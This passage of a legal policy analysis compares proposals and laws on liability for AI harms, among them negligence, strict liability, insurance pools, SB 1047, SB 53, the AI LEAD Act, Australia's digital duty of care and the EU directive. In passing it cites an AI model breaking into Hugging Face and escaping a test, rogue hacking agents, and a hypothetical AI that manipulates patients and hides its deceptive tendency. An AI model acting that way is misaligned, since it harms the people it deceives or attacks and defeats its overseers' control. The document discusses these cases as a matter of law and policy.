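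Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence law. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could treat the release of a dangerous model the same way. Ramakrishnan is probably right about the law, at least for a model whose dangers clearly outweigh its uses. Weil's worry is more persuasive for a very useful model with a small, disputed chance of causing a disaster, because a jury would have little evidence to judge by. But the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that, under current law, courts are unlikely to adopt Weil's solution of strict liability for AI makers if the courts consider AI socially useful.

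Weil proposes the punitive damages to address the insolvency problem. He imagines an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a drug with a serious risk of extreme side effects. Too few people volunteer, so it manipulates others into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, but Weil would also make the company pay for the risk of a much worse outcome, since a system with the same tendency to deceive might have hidden that tendency until it could do far more harm.

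This approach works only if such near misses are much more common than catastrophes. The developer worth $50 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. If there were 20 near misses for every catastrophe, it would face a 2% chance of a near miss. An award of $50 billion each time would give it an expected cost of $1 billion, the same as the expected harm to the public. With only five near misses for every catastrophe, the expected cost would fall to $250 million, and a larger award would not raise it because the company would have nothing left to pay with. Weil accepts this limit and would consider requiring approval before release, as the US does for drugs, if near misses proved rare.

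American law would also make it hard to award the punitive damages Weil proposes. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, which a careful developer would not have shown. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will be constitutional. It held in 2007 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Judges may consider harm that the plaintiff narrowly escaped, but most of Weil's award would reflect the danger to everyone else. A statute could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the constitutional limits would still apply.

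Compulsory insurance would take effect before anyone was hurt. Regulators would estimate the most harm a system was likely to cause, and its developer would have to buy enough insurance to cover it. The insurer would want to evaluate the system before setting a price, and might refuse to insure it. The developer would then pay for the risk through its premiums, even if the possible harm was more than the company could pay for itself. This part of Weil's plan deals with insolvency most directly, but it depends on insurers being willing to sell the policies.

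### A bill limited to catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out a model bill that would apply strict liability only to very large harms. A developer would be liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm could come from one event or build up over any 12 months.

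The bill covers only developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. Businesses that deploy the models, university researchers and ordinary users would be exempt. Victims and attorneys general could sue without proving carelessness or a defect. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, a victim could collect the whole sum from any of them. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted on its own, or use contracts to pass the cost to their business customers. A company that released a model's weights would be responsible for the next five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or modified versions of it.

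The 12-month rule could matter even without a single large disaster, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to 100 separate deaths in a year. If the bill covered these cases, the families would still have to prove causation, but not that the developer was careless.

The bill would not cover the Hugging Face or Medicare break-ins, which fell far below its thresholds, so it leaves out the near misses that Weil most wants to penalise. The institute's summary also mentions no compulsory insurance, so a developer worth $50 billion would still have little financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $100 billion or $1 trillion. The bill's main benefit is that victims of a large disaster would not have to prove what happened inside a lab.

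### What strict liability might discourage

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability, which also underlies his case for negligence, is that it makes a developer pay for all the harm its model contributes to, even though other people enjoy much of the benefit. Weil answers that if the benefits of AI exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and continue at much the same pace. Liability would slow them down only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, and society should want caution then. He has proposed government support, such as grants, tax credits and prizes, for benefits that nobody pays for.

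That reply works for the decision to build a model, but less well for decisions about what the model should do. Suppose a user asks for code that is probably for an innocent purpose but could also help in an attack. Even a developer with a generous grant would lose money if the user turned out to be a criminal, so it would have a reason to make the model refuse. Only a subsidy for answering such requests would change this, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run such a scheme.

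Strict liability could instead apply only to a model's most dangerous abilities, such as designing new diseases. Ramakrishnan thinks the boundary would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is clearly dangerous, but courts would also have to classify models that find flaws in complicated software and models that find them only in simple programs. The important difference is how much risk each model creates, which a court would consider anyway in a negligence case. Under one influential statement of American law, an activity in common use cannot be abnormally dangerous. Strict liability might therefore stop applying to models that can attack power grids as more companies build them.

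The institute's bill avoids much of this problem because liability under it depends on the size of the harm, not on a list of abilities. But it would still discourage some useful releases. An openly available model that is good at hacking can help thousands of organisations find and fix their own security weaknesses. If a criminal used it in one foreseeable catastrophic attack, its developer would be liable under the bill even if the model had prevented several others.

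Liability also affects what developers investigate and what they tell the public. Under a negligence rule, the most damaging evidence in a company's files would be that it knew of a danger and did nothing. Under strict liability, the company is liable once a victim proves that its model caused the harm, so Ramakrishnan expects it to have a stronger reason not to collect evidence about causation. Negligence law at least lets a jury find a company careless for releasing a model in a way that leaves no record of its use.

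But Weil also sees a benefit in strict liability. Developers understand their systems better than regulators do, and a company that has to pay for every accident has a strong reason to use that knowledge to prevent them. Both effects are plausible. Strict liability rewards a developer for finding a fault and fixing it quietly, but it also increases the financial risk of leaving evidence that connects the model to an injury. It would not necessarily have made OpenAI tell Australia about the Medicare breach sooner.

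To discourage secrecy, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators allow extra damages when a developer causes harm and either fails to discover and disclose it or has not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired evaluators could be personally liable. He doubts that even these rules would be enough. In a 2024 newspaper article, he argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing and wants the law to require independent checks before anyone is hurt.

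### Protection in exchange for certification

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was then a fellow at Fathom, would encourage such checks by protecting developers from some lawsuits. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to join would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

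Several certifying bodies would compete, each with its own technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They would assess the whole company, including models it uses only in-house, because individual models change too quickly. Ball also thinks labs would run less risk of breaking antitrust law if they shared safety information through an intermediary such as a certifying body.

The certifiers could examine a lab before an accident, which a court cannot do. But competition between them could weaken the standards, since a developer might choose the most lenient one. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold risky mortgage investments also paid for their ratings. Ball's plan includes government oversight and safeguards against falling standards, and its success would depend on whether officials were willing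 to shut down a lax certifier.

The plan would also limit victims' claims. If OpenAI had held a certificate, families like those in Tumbler Ridge might have been unable to sue over what a user did, even if they could prove that the company had been careless in that case. But certification covers only misuse, so it would not have protected OpenAI from a claim over the model that broke into Hugging Face, which no customer had misused. Ball's proposal would therefore protect developers least where their responsibility is clearest, which is a point in its favour.

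### Nuclear power's shared insurance

Nuclear power offers a model for harms too large for one company to pay for. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American nuclear plant must buy private insurance, now $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, for a total of about $16 billion. The industry's liability is capped at that total, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

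Because all the nuclear operators would pay for one operator's accident, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up an organisation to inspect its own plants. A similar pool might encourage AI labs to check one another's precautions. But it would cover little of the cost of the worst disasters. If six labs each promised $5 billion, the pool would cover 3% of a $1 trillion loss.

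Weil rejects the cap on liability because a company has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the amount it might have to pay. He thinks a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. He also points out that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but no one can yet write rules that would do the same for an advanced AI system. Legislators could keep the shared fund and drop the cap, so that a careless lab would have to pay whatever the fund did not.

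### What insurers cover now

Insurers have been moving to exclude AI risks from their ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader clause for some professional and directors' policies that excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI. A business that gives an agent access to its customers' accounts may therefore discover after an accident that its usual policy does not pay.

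Specialist policies fill part of the gap. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and pays if a system does worse than its provider promised. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began in 2025 to cover losses from AI mistakes, including a chatbot's false statements. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance for AI agents to a safety standard and regular tests. A company has to show that its agent is reasonably safe before it can buy this cover, which is a small version of what Weil hopes for.

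Frontier developers need much more than these policies provide. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss. Insurers have few past accidents to base prices on, and they worry that one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one developer that led to 10,000 claims at once.

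Compulsory insurance on the scale Weil has in mind would therefore need government help. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies, and Congress agreed in 2002 to share the largest losses if insurers offered the cover again. A similar promise for AI would make insurance easier to buy, but taxpayers would bear part of the risk the labs create.

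## Duties of care written into legislation

Compulsory insurance and a shared compensation fund would need new statutes. Legislators could also write the duty of care themselves instead of leaving it to judges. Those in the United States, Australia and Europe have tried several versions, which differ in whom they bind, how much care they require, which harms they cover, who enforces them and whether victims can sue.

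### California's vetoed duty

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep these models from creating an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers would also have needed a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit.

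Under the bill, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how good its safety protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A jury might consider similar evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

Only the state could have enforced the duty. Victims would have kept their existing tort claims but gained no new ones. The attorney general could have sued over an imminent threat to public safety before anyone was hurt. Private citizens can rarely do this, so it was the bill's most important addition to negligence law.

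Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. These objections concern the threshold more than the duty. The veto also left the general duty in California's Civil Code untouched, and that duty has no threshold.

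### Frameworks, incident reports and audits

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which contains no general duty of care. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and how it protects its model weights. But the law does not set the thresholds, so a developer could comply by choosing lenient ones and following them.

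SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model counts if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, may not meet either test.

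New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, was closer to SB 1047. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

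Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. An auditor can catch a company that publishes a strict framework and ignores it, but can do less if the framework is weak.

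These laws do not give injured people a right to sue under them. A plaintiff could still argue that a developer's violation of one was evidence of negligence, but only if the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury. This argument would help the victims of an engineered virus much more than the family of a teenager who died by suicide.

There has been little enforcement. New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows the weakness of holding companies to frameworks they write themselves. California's November suit over the Hugging Face break-in relied on older laws.

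### A right to sue over companion chatbots

California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, is much narrower but lets users sue. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, and excludes customer-service bots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also maintain a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

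Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. The minimum makes it worthwhile to sue over a modest loss. The statute also creates a duty of care, so judges don't have to decide whether a chatbot company owes its users one.

Causation is still a problem, since a missing reminder to take a break will rarely explain a death the way a missing suicide protocol might. Adam Raine died more than eight months before SB 243 took effect, so his parents have to rely on the general law.

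### The AI LEAD Act

The broadest liability bill in Congress is the US Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), known as the AI LEAD Act. Senator Dick Durbin introduced it in September 2025. It would define an AI system as a product, which would end the dispute over whether a chatbot is one. A person harmed by an AI system could then sue its developer in federal court on any of four grounds:

- The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
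- It failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings.
- The system did not match an express warranty.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use or misuse.

The last of these is strict liability, under which the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care", and even if the victim had never dealt with the developer. For the design claim, the plaintiff would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Parents like the Raines might point, as that alternative, to the earlier instructions under which they allege ChatGPT refused questions about self-harm.

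The bill also contains a malfunction doctrine, so a plaintiff would not always have to prove the specific error. Breaking a safety statute would make the system defective with respect to the dangers the statute addressed, but obeying one would not be a complete defence. Companies could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit their liability.

The warranty claim could give safety commitments more legal force than they have now. An express warranty would include any material promise or statement of fact about the product. If a company promised that its chatbot would alert parents to signs of suicide, and the chatbot failed to, a family could sue without proving carelessness, though they would still have to show that the failure caused the harm. Vague boasts about safety would probably not qualify as warranties.

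The strict-liability claim applies to a system's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, so it would not cover a model that escaped during an internal test. The bill also leaves "defective condition" largely undefined for this claim. If judges required proof of an alternative design for this claim too, it would differ much less from negligence. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse unless it passes before the present Congress ends in January 2027.

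### Children's safety and rogue agents

The Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing their features to prevent listed harms to minors, such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate approved it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024 as part of a larger package, but the House never voted on it. Civil liberties groups objected that platforms would hide lawful material about sexuality or mental health to avoid action by the Federal Trade Commission. Supporters answered that the duty applied to design and would not stop a child from searching for anything.

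The House's version, released in December 2025, dropped the duty of care and would instead require platforms to have reasonable policies on a shorter list of harms. The two chambers have not settled the dispute, and *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) described the proposed duty as stalled. Even the Senate's version would do little about chatbots that people use alone, because it was written mainly for services where users share material with one another.

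In a separate effort prompted by OpenAI's hacking incidents, senators of both parties called in autumn 2026 for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They did so partly to give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal liability would go well beyond a duty of care, because prosecutors usually have to prove more than ordinary carelessness.

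The bill with the best prospects may not deal with liability. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were drafting AI safety legislation in September, and Cruz described its subject as catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that people following the talks considered it the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Representative Ro Khanna wanted more, including certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December.

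### Attempts to override state law

Some members of Congress would rather limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach one to the annual defence bill failed that December. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

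In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating the development of AI or penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. Depending on its wording, such a law could end suits like those over Tumbler Ridge. Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws by early December 2026.

A federal override could also affect negligence law, which is mostly state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also barred injured patients' negligence claims. In 2002, it had let a boating-accident suit continue because the federal statute displaced only a state "law or regulation" and expressly preserved common-law liability. A federal AI statute that did not address liability could therefore eliminate victims' claims without replacing them. The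 AI LEAD Act avoids this by overriding state law only where the two conflict and letting states give more protection.

### Australia's digital duty of care

Australia has gone furthest towards a broad statutory duty. The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), which appeared on 8 September, would require anyone responsible for an online service to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable".

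Australia's workplace safety law uses the same phrase. The company must first weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm, what it knew or should have known, and which precautions were available, and only then consider their cost, including whether it is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk. This test is stricter than Learned Hand's formula. Suppose a safeguard against messages that encourage self-harm costs A$2 million a year and prevents A$1.5 million of expected harm. Under Hand's formula, the company could leave it out. Under the Australian test it probably could not, because a cost one third higher than the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

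The draft expressly covers services that let people generate material with AI and share it through other online services. A chatbot that someone uses alone could instead be a "designated internet service", a category that includes most websites. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, already applies that category to generative AI. The version introduced in October covered AI chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*. The duty falls on whoever provides a service or can control it from day to day, so a lab that only supplies the model inside another company's app may not owe it.

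The draft has one list of harms for everyone, including material or conduct that encourages suicide, terrorism, violence or crime. Services must also protect children from a second list, which covers pornography, bullying, encouragement of eating disorders and anything else that could seriously harm a child. The draft would probably not cover the man who asked a chatbot about painkillers, because a mistaken dose does not encourage anything on the first list. If he had been 15, the open-ended clause for children would have covered him.

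Companies must assess their risks in writing at least once a year, and again before any change that could create new risks. They must keep each assessment for six years and give it to the eSafety Commissioner within 30 days of a request. Failing to investigate is itself a breach under these rules, whereas ordinary negligence law can discourage a company from testing.

The draft set a maximum penalty of 60,000 penalty units, or about A$109 million for a company, and gave victims no right to sue. Parliament changed it considerably:

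- The government removed the minister's power to add new harms to the lists, and exempted material such as journalism and academic research, according to The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026).
- On 28 October the House of Representatives passed the bill with an amendment on chatbots and children. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) pointed out that this is narrower than some headlines suggested. A chatbot must simulate emotional intimacy and also foster a child's dependence on it in place of human relationships.
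- The government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate, and in return it let individuals and groups sue and raised the maximum fine to 5% of global revenue, as Stan (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, reported.

Parliament passed the bill on 25 November 2026. It requires services to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment", as quoted in Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The duty takes effect in about a year, so no court has yet decided what action is appropriate.

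The right to sue strengthens the law and adds compensation to its purpose. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University in Melbourne, said the original plan was to prevent harm and offered no dedicated route to compensation for people already hurt (So (2026), in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). Victims will no longer depend on the eSafety Commissioner to take up their case, but they will still have to link the company's breach to their injury.

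### Chatbots under Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain also set out to create a single broad duty. Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, developed the idea for the charity Carnegie UK, and the government adopted it in a 2019 white paper. The Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, instead contains many separate duties, mainly for search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content. These services must assess the risks of illegal content and content harmful to children, and take proportionate measures against them. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act gives victims no general right to damages.

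Chatbots fit these categories badly. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with other users, if it searches several websites or databases, or if it can generate pornography. The Act therefore covers an app where people build characters for others to talk to, but may not cover a chatbot that answers one person from its training data. In January 2026 Ofcom investigated X over sexual images made with Grok, but said the Act did not let it investigate the stand-alone Grok service for creating illegal images. The next month, the government promised to extend the illegal-content duties to all chatbots.

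### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union has chosen products liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include a lab whose model runs inside another company's chatbot.

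The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges may take into account the product's ability to keep learning after release. Compensation covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Someone with a diagnosed delusional disorder would therefore avoid an obstacle that American negligence law places on claims for purely mental harm. Compensation also covers damage to property, unless the victim used the property only for work, and loss of data that the victim never used for work. Only people can claim, so a company like Hugging Face could not.

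Because the developer controls the evidence, a court can order it to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents enough to make the claim plausible. The court must presume a defect if the developer refuses to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

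A maker can still escape liability by showing that the science of the day could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Chatbot companies are also likely to argue that a wrong answer is only information. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product after a reader followed its mistaken advice to leave grated horseradish on her foot for hours instead of minutes. The revised directive still excludes information as such. A patient harmed by a chatbot's advice can reply that the product is the software, and that bad answers make it defective. That seems the better argument, but no court has yet applied the new rules to a chatbot.

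A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for carelessness by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault caused what the system did. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose losses the product rules don't cover, such as companies and people who have lost only money, must rely on each country's own law.

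### How the laws compare

| Law or bill | Who is bound | Care required | Harms that count | Who enforces it | Can victims sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of the largest, costliest models | Reasonable care, a safety protocol and audits | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | State attorney general | No |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Mainly large frontier developers | Publish and follow a framework, and report incidents; Illinois adds audits | Catastrophes | State officials | No |
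| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Specific steps, such as a suicide protocol | Mainly self-harm and harm to minors | Injured users | Yes |
| AI LEAD Act (not passed) | Developers, and some businesses that use their systems | Reasonable care, with strict liability for defects | Harm from the use of an AI system | Federal and state attorneys general, and victims | Yes |
| Kids Online Safety Act, Senate version (not passed) | Platforms that minors use | Reasonable care in design | Listed harms to minors | Federal Trade Commission | No |
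| Australia's digital duty of care | Online services, including chatbots | Appropriate action to ensure a safe environment | Listed serious harms, and more for children | eSafety Commissioner and victims | Yes |
| UK Online Safety Act | Sharing, search and pornography services, including some chatbots | Risk assessments and proportionate measures | Illegal content, and content harmful to children | Ofcom | No |
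| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | None; liability depends on a defect | Death, injury, psychological illness, and some losses of property or data | Victims | Yes |

Only officials can enforce the American laws written for catastrophes, while most of the laws that let victims sue cover products and services already in public use. If a model does damage while a lab is testing it, the state catastrophe laws may require a report, but the injured person has to rely on ordinary negligence law, or on the strict-liability bill described in the previous section if a legislature passes it.

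These laws also differ in how well they protect people who don't use the product. The EU directive protects anyone injured by a defective product, including bystanders, and the AI LEAD Act does not require a contract. SB 243 was written for users. Australia's draft recognised that material or conduct can cause harm even if no user experienced it, which might help the victim of a user's crime. However, the statute mainly concerns what people encounter online.

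### A broad duty or specific rules

Specific rules are easier to follow than broad duties. An operator can program a reminder every three hours and prove that it did so, but nobody can be sure in advance what "appropriate action" means. Australia's opposition spokesperson on communications, Sarah Henderson, complained of "undefined concepts of harm", and US officials warned that vague requirements would push companies to overhaul their services merely to avoid liability. This worry is serious when fines can reach 5% of global revenue. But specific rules may leave users unprotected, since a company can obey every rule in SB 243 and still release a model that agrees with whatever a despairing adult tells it.

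Workplace safety law has dealt with this problem for half a century. In 1974 Britain replaced much of its complicated set of factory rules with a general duty to keep workers safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and its regulator explained the duty in codes and guidance. Deaths at work have since fallen by more than four fifths, though the decline of mining and heavy industry accounts for part of that. But the 1974 Act did not let injured workers sue for breach of the general duty, and Australia's workplace law doesn't either. Australia's online law now combines a broad duty with private lawsuits, so both judges and the regulator will interpret the duty, and they may disagree. The September draft let the eSafety Commissioner publish guidelines. Courts could treat a company that followed them as having probably done enough, but not treat compliance as a complete defence.

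A broad duty should also adapt better. Britain wrote its categories before most people had used a chatbot, and Ofcom found the gap when it needed to act. In Australia, a review found that existing rules had not kept pace with changes online, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). Fixed thresholds also go out of date quickly. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a more efficient method could produce an equally dangerous model with fewer. But Australia's duty is less adaptable than its name suggests, because it depends on lists of harms. Parliament had to add emotional dependence on chatbots to the lists while it was considering the bill, and since the minister can no longer extend them, covering the next unforeseen harm to adults will require another amendment.

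The strongest argument against a broad duty is that it threatens free expression. A company that risks a huge fine for leaving something up and nothing for taking it down will take down too much. *Digital duty of care* (2026), an analysis of the Australian draft by the law firm Mallesons, raised this possible chilling effect. In 2022 Britain's government abandoned duties about material that was legal but harmful to adults, after critics made the same point. In the United States, the Ninth Circuit upheld an order in 2024 blocking a California law that made online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful material, because making companies judge speech on the state's behalf probably violated the First Amendment. Australia's risk assessments would face the same challenge in the United States.

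This objection applies to what a chatbot writes, and hardly at all to whether a lab sealed its test environment, guarded its model weights or gave a hacking model to a customer it had not vetted. A broad duty, with a public official able to act before harm occurs, best suits these security and access decisions, because methods change fastest there and legislators are least able to write detailed rules. For conversations with adults, specific rules such as crisis referrals and honest disclosure pose less of a threat to lawful speech than a broad duty would. Legislators have so far done nearly the reverse. Australia has imposed its broad duty on online material, while the American states ask the labs building the most dangerous models mainly to publish their own rules and follow them.
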